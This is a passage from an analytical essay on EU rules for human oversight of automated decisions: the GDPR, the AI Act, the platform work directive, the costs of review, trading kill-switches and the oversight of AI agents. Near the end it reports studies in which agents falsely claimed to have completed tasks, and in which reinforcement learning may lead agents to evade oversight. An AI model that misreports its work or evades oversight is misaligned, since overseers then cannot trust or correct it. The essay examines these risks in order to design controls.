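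The strictest rule, at the end of Article 10, is that only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or take any equally damaging decision. Software can assign deliveries to couriers and flag an account that two people seem to share, but it cannot suspend the account. On the plain wording, a platform that suspects an account has been stolen needs a person to suspend it, even in the middle of the night.

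Here the law does require the human in the loop that critics attribute to Article 14, but only for a short list of decisions. The thousands of job assignments made each hour remain automatic.

In most of the EU, this is not yet true in practice. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. The fourth seems to be Lithuania, judging by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About half of the other 24 countries in Simet and Bacciarelli's count were still debating bills, and France was drafting one. Hungary had not started when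 the law firm CMS wrote *From gig to guarantee*.

The delay matters because a directive binds states, so a courier normally cannot enforce it against a private company until it is part of national law. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". States that are late risk fines. Until national law includes the directive, couriers in most countries have to rely on the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did.

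### The pending rewrite of Article 22

That fallback may change. The Commission proposed two omnibus laws in November 2025, and only the one on AI has passed. The other would amend the GDPR, among other laws, and would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU, according to a European Trade Union Institute study cited in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026).

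Under the Commission's text, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" in the same three cases as today, and the right to human intervention would remain. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". Where several automated methods work equally well, the preamble would have the company choose the least intrusive. The company would therefore compare automated methods only with each other, and no longer with a decision made by an officer.

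EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two are logically equivalent, since "forbidden except in three cases" and "allowed only in three cases" permit the same decisions. The framing could still matter in court, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. But the Commission's wording of the contract exception would change far more for the bank. Today a regulator could object that forty mortgage applications a week leave an officer plenty of time to decide, but under that wording the objection would fail.

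By March 2026, the member states had dropped the new framing in a first Council draft. EDRi welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April, the Council's Presidency explained in a note with its second draft, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that several governments had wanted to keep the prohibition. The draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated on 21 May opens with the existing right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, followed by the three exceptions, and repeats the safeguards of human intervention and the right to contest a decision.

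The governments moved much closer to the Commission on necessity, however. The preamble in the Presidency's version also says that a contract decision can be "necessary" even if a human could have taken it. Because this appears only in the preamble, it gives the bank somewhat weaker assurance than the Commission's wording, which is in the article itself.

Ambassadors agreed the Council's final negotiating position, document 14756/26, on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The wording of Article 22 may have changed between May and October. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) summarises the main GDPR changes in the agreed text without mentioning automated decisions, which is weak evidence that there was no major change.

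Parliament has no position yet. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament's position in February, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. The EU's data protection authorities want the Article 22 changes clarified to make them "meaningful and legally sound" (SCL, *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*).

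### One loan refusal under both laws

Suppose it is January 2028, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the bank, and Article 22 of the GDPR is unchanged. A self-employed designer applies online for an €8,000 loan. Her score falls below the cut-off, and the bank refuses her a second later.

| Moment | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The bank sets up the scorer | It assigns a trained officer who can override and stop the system | It needs one of the three exceptions, or an officer with real influence on each refusal |
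| The scorer refuses the designer | Nobody has to read her file, unless the provider's instructions require it | Nobody has to read it if an exception applies; otherwise an officer must consider it before the refusal goes out |
| She asks why | The bank explains the scorer's role and the main elements of the decision, where other EU law does not already entitle her to this | The bank explains how it used her data to reach the result |
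| She contests the refusal | Neither Article 14 nor Article 86 entitles her to a new look | An officer with authority to change the result reconsiders it and hears her side |
| Refusals of self-employed people double in a week | The officer should notice, and can stop the scorer | Article 22 requires no one to watch for this |

The GDPR is the law that can require a person to review the designer's application before she gets her answer at nine in the evening, but only if the bank has no exception to rely on. If legislators repealed Article 14 of the AI Act, she could still have an officer reconsider her case. The repeal would remove the oversight in the bottom row of the table, where an officer notices that something has gone wrong for a whole group of applicants, most of whom will never contest anything.

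Even if Article 22 were repealed entirely, the bank would still have to review individual decisions when consumers ask. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets a consumer demand human intervention, including an explanation and a review of the decision, whenever the credit assessment "involves" automated processing. The processing does not have to be solely automated.

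## How much human review slows decisions and what it costs

Sometimes a person does review every case, because the GDPR or the provider's instructions require it or because the bank feels safer that way. The efficiency argument then depends on its next two premises, that the person slows decisions down and that the delay does harm. People who call review slow may mean latency (each applicant's wait), throughput (decisions per day) or the labour cost of each decision.

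Hiring more officers restores throughput, but each applicant must still wait for the review itself. If an officer needs six minutes for a file, the applicant waits at least six minutes, however many officers the bank employs.

### An invented lender with 5,000 applications a day

Suppose the bank opens an online lending arm that receives 5,000 applications a day, and an officer takes six minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 500 hours a day. An officer who spends 85% of a seven-hour day on files has just under six hours for reviews, so the bank needs about 84 officers. If only 8% of applications go to an officer, reviews take 40 hours a day and the bank needs about seven officers.

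These numbers are made up, except for the wage. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus, uses €40 an hour as a rough labour cost in information services. Loan officers may cost more or less.

| | Every application reviewed | 8% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed a day | 5,000 | 400 |
| Officers | about 84 | about 7 |
| Labour cost a day | €23,520 | €1,960 |
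| Labour cost per application received | €4.70 | €0.39 |
| Labour cost a year (250 working days) | €5.9 million | €490,000 |

A cost of €4.70 hardly matters on an €8,000 loan, but it may well exceed the lender's profit on a €60 pair of shoes bought in instalments.

The minutes per file count as much as the number of files. Suppose the system decides alone, 15 in every 1,000 applicants contest the result, and an officer needs half an hour to hear each one out. That makes 75 files a day and 37.5 hours of work, nearly as much as a six-minute look at 400 files. (The bank could also tell its officers to spend one minute on each file, but then it is doubtful what they would still notice.)

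If the bank hires too few officers, applications pile up. Sixty officers working without breaks could review 4,200 files in a seven-hour day, so the backlog would grow by 800 applications a day and reach 8,000 after two working weeks.

### Why files wait even when there are enough officers

Even an adequately staffed office has queues. For a single reviewer, the standard formula is:

average wait = utilisation / (service rate − arrival rate)

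The service rate is the number of files a reviewer can review in an hour, and the arrival rate is the number that come in each hour. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, which gives the share of her time she is busy.

The formula is easier to believe once one sees where it comes from. If she is busy a share *u* of the time, a new file finds on average *u*/(1 − *u*) files ahead of it, including the one on her desk. At 80% that is 0.8/0.2, or four files. Each takes six minutes, so the new file waits 24 minutes. For an officer who can review ten files an hour:

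| Files arriving an hour | Share of time busy | Files ahead, on average | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 114 minutes |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | almost 10 hours |

Files wait even though the reviewer can handle ten an hour and only eight come in on average, because they arrive irregularly. She cannot use the idle time from a quiet quarter of an hour to review six files that arrive together later, and the closer she is to capacity, the longer she takes to clear a rush.

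The formula assumes that files arrive at random, that some take much longer to review than others, and that the reviewer takes them in order. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long. The formula also gives long-run averages, so at 9.9 files an hour her working day would end before the queue reached its long-run length.

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 an hour, the bank officer's workload rises by 19% and the wait for review almost quintuples, although each review still takes six minutes. If an application takes two hours in total, six minutes are human review and the other 114 are queueing, because the bank runs its officer near capacity. At €40 an hour, a file costs €4.21 when she handles 9.5 an hour and €5.00 when she handles eight, so the lower workload costs only 79 cents more per file and shortens the wait by 90 minutes.

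Sharing a queue also shortens the wait. If the lender's 84 officers take files from one list, and applications arrive during office hours, the corresponding formula for many reviewers gives an average wait of a few seconds. For selective review, with seven officers and 400 files, the average wait is about two and a half minutes. Full review would then add little more than six minutes to each decision, and selective review would add eight or nine minutes to 8% of decisions.

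Officers' limited working hours are a bigger problem. Someone who applies at nine in the evening waits twelve hours for an officer who starts at nine in the morning, and someone who applies on Friday evening waits until Monday. An online lender that promises an answer at any hour would need officers on duty around the clock, and many of them would sit idle at night because few files come in then.

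Human review always adds some time to a decision, but most of a long delay comes from staffing and opening hours, which the bank controls.

### When a delay of minutes or hours matters

Many decisions covered by Annex III are already slow. Manchester City Council's *The benefits service* page reports that new benefit claims took an average of 19.5 days from receipt to decision in 2023/24, against a target of less than 20. The AI Act doesn't apply to British councils, but deciding on public benefits is a typical high-risk use. A six-minute review would add about 0.02% to that time. Even with a two-hour queue, the added time would be less than 0.5%, too little for a claimant to notice.

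Hiring is similar for applicants, who may expect to wait weeks for a reply, but human review can take the employer a lot of labour. If 20,000 people apply for one job, spending six minutes on each application takes 2,000 hours, or a month's work for sixteen recruiters. The third premise is then right that review is costly, although the cost is in wages rather than delay.

For credit at the checkout, latency itself hurts, since six minutes is long enough to lose the sale. Selective review, with an officer seeing only the doubtful cases, would spare most shoppers the wait. (Some systems have to act within milliseconds, and there no amount of staffing would make prior review possible.)

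### What public authorities have measured

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has used statistical models to sort temporary visa applications from China and India since 2018, and in January 2022 it added a model for all other countries. The models approve the eligibility part of straightforward applications. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, an officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada, makes the final decision, and can overturn the finding on eligibility.

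IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that simple files can go through the eligibility assessment 87% faster this way. If that means 87% less time, a ten-minute assessment would take 78 seconds. The figure covers only one step in processing simple files, so the total wait may have fallen much less. The department claims only that some applicants get their decisions sooner.

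Still, Canada sped up that step considerably while an officer continued to decide every one of these visa applications. Critics who compare human review with a hypothetical instant decision overlook that a process with human review, though slower than full automation, can be much faster than it was before the software was introduced.

Canada has also removed the officer in some cases. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists a temporary measure that let the system itself give final approval to people from Ukraine who needed emergency travel papers, presumably because speed mattered more than a second check. But the department allows automation only in the applicant's favour. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* states that none of its AI tools can refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. Scotland applies the same principle to its Scottish Child Payment. According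 to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*, a computer may decide a claim without human intervention only if the outcome is favourable.

Both governments therefore save time on approvals and accept a slower process for everyone else. That seems sensible, although some of the people who wait for an official do qualify, and their cases only look complicated.

Larger time savings on record come from automating paperwork. The software company UiPath says in *From 27 days to 12 hours* that the US Department of Veterans Affairs cut the time it needs to register a claim by 26 days, and that three quarters of claims now need no manual work at this stage. These figures come from UiPath's own marketing, and registration happens before anybody decides the claim. If the time saving is roughly right, veterans had been waiting nearly four weeks before review of their claims could begin.

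None of these figures isolates the delay caused by human oversight. To measure it, an authority or a lender would have to run the same system with and without human approval and compare the waiting times.

### The Commission's estimate of €7,764

The official cost estimate for human oversight goes back to the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. They took an average AI system, worth €170,000, and priced oversight at €7,764:

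- a tenth of an experienced data scientist's post, at €6,400 a year
- €500 for additional software
- 27 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, or €864, for hiring, software upgrades and training

The Commission's impact assessment rounded this to between €5,000 and €8,000 a year. It described oversight as a cost that the system's user (the "deployer" in the final Act) might or might not incur, depending on the use.

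A tenth of a seven-hour day is 42 minutes, enough for seven six-minute reviews. The hypothetical lender receives 5,000 applications a day. Reviewing all of them would cost €5.9 million a year, about 750 times the official estimate, so that estimate can only describe someone who watches the system and occasionally steps in. Even for that, 42 minutes a day seems little at a lender of this size.

The gap depends on what the law requires. If Article 14 lets the officer stay on the loop, as its text suggests for most systems, the Commission's figure may be too low for a busy lender but is still the right kind of estimate. If regulators followed the Spanish agency AESIA and recommended a human in the loop even at high volumes, the figure would be useless.

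The study acknowledges uncertainty about which form of oversight regulators would consider meaningful, how many existing systems already had enough oversight, and whether some would need a redesign. It then assumes one set of measures for all systems.

In the Commission's 2020 consultation, some respondents objected that human oversight is especially harmful where a fast response is essential, or where a machine could do the work much more cheaply without a person continuously involved. But the cost estimate includes only staff and software, so it leaves out lost sales and the harm to claimants who wait an extra day for money.

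Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022), a paper on costs for small firms, points to another weakness, which is that the official method does not distinguish between providers and users. This matters little for documentation, which the provider writes once, but more for oversight, because each user needs its own overseer. In the study's example, one developer sells the same system to three companies for €50,000 each. The total of €150,000 is less than the value of one average system, so the method allots slightly less than a tenth of a data scientist to all three companies combined.

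### Where the €30 billion and €400,000 figures come from

Several of the larger figures reported in the press come from the same study. Its cost estimates for five requirements, including oversight, add up to €29,277, or 17% of the assumed €170,000. Oversight makes up about a quarter of that total. The compliance news service DataGuidance reported the total as roughly €30,000 and 17% of the investment in an average AI product.

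In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation wrote that the Act would add 17% to all AI spending and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by CEPS, the think tank that led the study behind the 17% figure, called this estimate grossly exaggerated. The main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of all AI systems, and the full 17% applies only to a company that doesn't already meet any of those requirements. CEPS suspected that the Center had multiplied 17% by the highest forecast of total AI investment.

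The Center's other well-known figure was that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS thought this was probably the sum of two of its own numbers, up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for making sure its products meet the rules) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The German MEP Axel Voss (2022) was evidently using the same €400,000 when he warned that this cost would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized firm, which he put at €1 million, by 40%.

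Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, defended counting quality management systems because they are expensive to set up. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already have them, so including them would be "misleading". Mueller has a point about start-ups, which may not have one. But quality management is a duty of providers, and the €400,000 doesn't include a loan officer's time.

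A similar sum appeared in March 2026 in the headline of Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and her article is about makers of machines and medical devices. Her figure is close to the old €30 billion, but that does not show that the two have the same origin.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, its staff reused the Commission's figures from 2021. They wrote that there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs", because most of the Act did not yet apply, and gave no new figure for oversight.

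The official cost totals exclude human oversight. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the requirements for high-risk systems would cost the economy between €100 million and €500 million in 2025. It based this estimate on the requirements for data, documentation and information, which fall on providers, and left out oversight because users pay for it. The Commission used the same total to calculate that postponing the high-risk rules would save €68 million to €204 million a year. That calculation also depends on a survey with 44 responses, from which Commission staff inferred that costs would be 34% higher without harmonised standards.

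Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, puts the expected savings from the whole proposal at up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that was to come from dropping the companies' duty to ensure AI literacy, and none of the itemised savings comes from lighter oversight. (The adopted law kept a weaker literacy duty, so the real saving is probably smaller.)

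This could mean that oversight costs little, or that nobody has tried to cost it properly. There is some support for the second reading. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, argues that the Act's main burden probably lies in its substantive demands on firms, which reforms aimed at reporting do not change. Oversight is one of those demands. The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) calls human oversight "a recurring concern across our interviews and analysis", so it seems less likely that the trade associations are silent about Article 14 because they are content with it.

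*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interview sessions with companies and civil society groups and a workshop with 15 participants. Companies complained of high compliance costs and longer development times, and some expected firms to avoid high-risk products. These concerns don't establish actual costs, and they may be about unclear legal wording as much as wages. Longer development times also delay a system's launch rather than its decisions, so a loan applicant would not wait longer for an answer, and hiring more loan officers would not shorten the delay.

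## Decisions made faster than a person can follow

More officers or longer opening hours can remove most of the delay in a loan decision, but they don't help when a system has to act before anyone could read its output. A bank has a fraction of a second to block a payment with a stolen card, and a share price can move while a trader is still reading the order. Requiring a person to approve each of these actions would defeat the purpose of the systems. This is the strongest form of the speed objection, but how much it counts against Article 14 depends first on which fast systems the article covers.

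### Fast systems on and off the high-risk list

Most fraud detection in banking is not on the high-risk list because of an exception in the credit-scoring entry of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. Software that only blocks stolen cards hardly needs the exception, since it does not assess whether anyone can repay a loan. The exception matters more for a system that both detects fraud and assesses creditworthiness. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Mondaq summarises them, such a system stays out of the high-risk category only if fraud detection is its main purpose.

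Other entries in Annex III have no such exception. The law firm William Fry points out that life and health insurance pricing has none, and the European Commission counts software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk. In the Commission's example, though, a case handler takes over after the software flags an application, so nothing has to happen in milliseconds.

Algorithmic trading, in which software generates orders for shares or other securities and sends them to the market, is not listed in Annex III. The European Commission's draft guidelines describe the annex as exhaustive, so trading stays outside it unless the Commission adds it by a delegated act.

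Annex III covers safety components used in running road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft guidelines apply this entry only to deployers officially designated as critical entities, so the same software can be high-risk at one water company and not at another. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the entry further by requiring that a safety component be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and by excluding systems that only optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate a task.

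In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples, software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while software that forecasts electricity demand or warns a control room of a coming outage is not. The distinction is not always obvious. One system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns is high-risk, but another that detects them for an operator to check is not.

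The Act also covers emergency services. The Commission's examples include software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and a system that predicts how a wildfire will spread and automatically dispatches crews.

So Article 14 does not slow down card payments or share trading, and the objection can only be about systems like the traffic lights. A city with 500 junctions whose lights change every 30 seconds needs 1,000 decisions a minute. Nobody could approve them all, and the most plausible reading of Article 14 does not require it. But the city must still be able to oversee the system effectively.

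### How people control a system without approving its actions

The city's engineers can set limits that the software cannot break, such as never giving crossing streams of traffic a green light together. Alarms can alert an operator when queues grow abnormally. The operator can stop the system, and the lights then switch to a fixed timetable as their safe state. The next day, engineers can review the records and change the limits.

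The EU has required controls of this kind for algorithmic trading since January 2018, under Delegated Regulation 2017/589. Its preamble, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016 supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), explains that different types of risk need different types of control. For an investment firm, the main ones are:

| When | What happens | Who or what acts |
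|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The firm tests the algorithm, authorises it, and limits the securities, prices, order values and positions it may trade | People |
| Before each order | The firm's system blocks orders outside a price band or above a maximum size, and caps the number of messages | Software |
| After a set number of repeated executions | The trading system switches off until a designated employee re-enables it | Software stops it, a person restarts it |
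| During trading | The trader in charge and an independent risk team monitor activity, with alerts within five seconds of a problem | People, prompted by software |
| In an emergency | The firm cancels any or all orders that have not yet been executed (the "kill functionality") | People |
| Afterwards | The firm checks its records, follows up signs of market manipulation and reviews its systems every year | Both |

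Human review of orders is selective. No one approves ordinary orders. The firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

The automatic limits are necessary because even a quick person reacts much more slowly than an algorithm trades. Suppose a faulty algorithm buys €200,000 of shares a second. The alert comes after five seconds, and the trader needs another 25 to understand it and stop the algorithm. By then the firm has bought €6 million of shares it did not want. With a position limit of €1 million, the software would have stopped buying after five seconds, before the trader could respond to the alert.

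Under the parallel rules for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, alerts must come within five seconds to be effective. There is no such deadline for the human response, which the European Commission wanted "as soon as possible", taking into account reasonable efficiency and expense. A firm therefore has to set its limits low enough to survive for as long as its staff realistically need to respond.

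The kill function cancels only orders still waiting in the market, so completed trades stand. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order so that it can cancel the faulty ones without cancelling everyone else's. It must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, which is close to the "safe state" that Article 14 requires.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

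On 1 August 2012, the order-routing software at Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, began sending unintended orders. The software did not use AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order.

In late July, Knight had installed new code on its servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated it. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, seven servers processed them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Power Peg should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested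 the function, so the server kept sending orders.

Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. This left Knight with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. The company lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had people monitoring its trading, but its systems gave them little useful warning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error involving Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The tool for monitoring positions raised no automatic alarm and did not display account limits. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could block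 orders.

Staff then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

The automatic cut-out after repeated executions is the European control that best fits this fault, because Power Peg kept repeating the same operation. A stop function would have helped only if someone had been prepared to use it before knowing what was wrong. Rules alone would not have been enough, because the United States already required firms like Knight to have controls on their market access, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating that requirement.

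### AI agents and their linked actions

A trading firm can express most of its limits as prices and quantities. Limits are harder to express for an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions itself, because it can take many kinds of action. Suppose the bank replaces its credit scorer with an agent that handles the whole application. The agent asks for missing payslips, queries a credit agency, calculates a score, and then sends a refusal or pays out the loan. The bank can correct a wrong score, but it cannot unsend an email, and it may struggle to recover the money.

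The AI Act does not define agents. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain that the Act covers an agent like any other AI system, and that the obligations depend on what the agent does, in which field, and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that answers customers' questions and processes refunds usually is not, unless it also feeds into decisions on credit or insurance.

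The bank could not avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among several smaller agents. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, even if some would be exempt on their own. A procedural tool stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not materially influence the decision. The bank had less help with how to oversee an agent. Nannini and colleagues found that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

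People can oversee an agent before, during or after its work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues for more oversight beforehand, because approving each action during the work destroys the autonomy that made the agent worth using, and looking for patterns afterwards can come too late. Laux is a co-author, so the paper is not independent support for his and Baum's earlier account of people on the loop.

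Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's email and calendar, handling dozens of items an hour. It declines some meetings, each time for a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, most of the declined requests come from students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader considers mentoring important and would never have accepted this pattern, but she could have approved each refusal without noticing it.

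### Setting the terms before the agent starts

Baum and colleagues propose that the person responsible write what they call a normative agenda before the agent starts work. For the bank's lending agent, it might contain:

- purposes, such as completing loan applications accurately, and which purpose comes first when they conflict
- boundaries, such as permission to request payslips but not to contact an employer
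- considerations for cases no rule settles, such as that an irregular income is not in itself a bad sign
- triggers for calling an officer, such as a document of an unfamiliar type or a sudden rise in refusals of self-employed people

The agent then works within these terms. When it finishes, or when a trigger stops it, the officer inspects what it did and revises the agenda. Oversight in advance therefore does not replace intervention during the work, and the triggers determine when it happens.

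The bank can reduce waiting further by holding only the actions that need a person's authority and letting the agent continue with steps that do not depend on them. Suppose an application takes 20 actions of three minutes each, and an officer takes half an hour to respond to each approval request. If every action needs approval, the application takes 11 hours. If only contacting the employer and paying out the loan need approval, it takes two hours, with the agent idle during both waits. If the agent requests approval early for contacting the employer and does other checks during that half hour, the total falls to an hour and a half. The agent still has to wait before paying out the loan, because that is the last step.

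This works only if the bank can tell which steps are independent. If the officer refuses to let the agent contact the employer, some checks may have been wasted, which is tolerable. It would be worse if the agent had already sent the applicant a letter that assumed approval.

An agent should not decide which of its own actions need approval. Nannini and colleagues identify restricting an agent's privileges outside the generative model as a specific compliance challenge, and warn that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, may lead an agent to evade oversight. If a bank's payment system rejects any transfer that lacks an officer's approval, the bank does not have to trust the agent to ask for it.

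### What limits set in advance can miss

Rules set in advance can fail because nobody can foresee everything. Knight Capital had a position limit but had not foreseen that old code would start running again. An agent that can take many kinds of action can do many more things its owner did not expect. A rule against sending customer data to strangers does not help if the bank never considered that the agent might post the data in a shared folder.

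Baum and colleagues accept that complete rules are impossible. They propose writing down what one can, making the agent hand over when a case is new or uncertain, and improving the agenda after each inspection. They also suggest testing draft agendas in simulations first. This approach seems right for small, frequent mistakes like the declined meetings, where the research leader can learn from a bad week what to add. It is much weaker for a rare mistake that nobody can undo, because the improvement comes after the harm. Handing over also depends on recognising that a case is unusual, and an agent that misunderstands a situation may well treat it as ordinary.

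Baum and colleagues also concede that the agenda could create an illusion of control. A bank could produce a thoughtful document and a full inspection calendar without changing anything the agent does. They think their conditions make this easier to identify but do not prevent it. Overseers also need time to read what the agent did and revise the agenda, which takes up some of the time saved on approvals.

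The inspection needs reliable records. *Agents of Chaos*, a red-teaming study that Baum and colleagues cite, provoked failures in working agents and catalogued eleven kinds. In one, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. An officer who reads only the agent's summary would miss this, so she also needs the bank's payment records and sent messages.

Baum and colleagues conclude that current agents do not meet their conditions in any demanding sense. If a high-risk agent needs this kind of oversight and the conditions cannot be met, they would postpone using it. Nannini and colleagues reach the narrower legal conclusion that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The efficiency argument is partly right about such agents, since the law may keep a useful system off the market. But faster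 approvals would not solve the problem, because nobody can reliably control or trace what these agents do.

### How far "stop" and "commensurate" stretch

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interrupt a system through a "stop" button or "a similar procedure". Such a procedure could be a command that withdraws an agent's access to a payment system. An automatic cut-out is probably not enough, because the European Commission's consolidated text gives the ability to interrupt the system to the people assigned to oversight. The operator of AI-controlled traffic lights, for example, would need her own way to stop the system, even if the software usually stops itself first.

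The system must also halt in a safe state, which is harder for an agent than for traffic lights. If an officer stops the lending agent halfway through refinancing a loan, it may have paid out the new loan without closing the old one. The provider has to work out in advance whether stopping means freezing, finishing the current step or undoing earlier ones, and the answer may differ by stage.

The word "commensurate" in paragraph 3 lets a provider rely on limits and alarms when a system acts too fast for a person to react. The draft European standard has a clause on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible, which suggests that its drafters expect some of these systems to comply. But the wording does not relax the requirement for fast systems. The measures must also match the system's autonomy, so a system that does more by itself will often need stronger ones.

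The power to override or reverse an output "in any particular situation" is the hardest part to apply. An operator cannot override a signal change that is over before she sees it, but she can take a junction out of automatic control. That is probably enough for traffic lights, because paragraph 4 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14. They leave open whether using an agent that fails their conditions would breach it, because what is commensurate depends on the case.

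Article 14 probably doesn't allow a high-risk agent that takes severe, irreversible actions too quickly for a person to follow and too unpredictably for limits set in advance. The bank can avoid building one by delaying only the payment. If the money leaves an hour after the agent's decision, an officer has time to stop a bad payment, and few borrowers would mind the wait.

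## Whether human review discards patterns found in large datasets

An hour's delay gives the officer time to stop a payment, but no way to check whether the system was right to approve the loan. According to the fourth premise of the efficiency argument, she cannot check this when the approval rests on a pattern in a large dataset.

They argued that the more complex a model is, the more time and expertise a person needs to understand its decisions. They therefore called a right to human review "essentially a tax" on systems whose calculations would be impractical for people, and predicted that companies would either use less data and simpler algorithms or give up on AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the EU's Article 29 Working Party* (2017) had made much the same prediction about guidelines that told reviewers to consider "all the available input and output data".

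How the cost of human review changes as datasets grow depends on what the reviewer has to check. Suppose the bank's system reads 4,000 card transactions for each applicant. If the officer has to read them too, at two seconds each, the review takes more than two hours and costs the bank about €89, compared with €4 for a six-minute review. Doubling the data would then double the cost. If she checks something else, the cost may not rise with the amount of data at all.

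The argument bundles three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- People cannot verify patterns drawn from very large datasets.
- A duty to review decisions pushes companies towards less accurate models.
- People who override the system make its decisions worse.

### Checking a result without repeating the calculation

Wallace and Castro are right that people cannot repeat the calculation. Forty variables form 780 pairs that might interact, and 9,880 sets of three. Nobody can weigh those in her head. (A computer can recompute the score in an instant, but it will also reproduce any mistake in the model.)

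Wallace and Castro argue that explanations matter less when someone can test a system's conclusion. For example, if a black-box system classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can check the result with a biopsy. The biopsy costs the same whether the software learned from a hundred photographs or ten million, so this example also counts against their claim that human review penalizes complex systems.

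Credit has no biopsy. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish diagnostic tasks, where there is a truth that people could in principle know now, from prognostic ones, where the answer lies in the future. A credit score is a prognosis. On the day of the decision, the officer can check only things around it:

- whether the inputs are right, for instance whether the income in the system matches the payslips
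- whether she knows a relevant fact that the system never received, such as a signed contract for a new job
- whether the applicant belongs to a group on which the provider has tested the model

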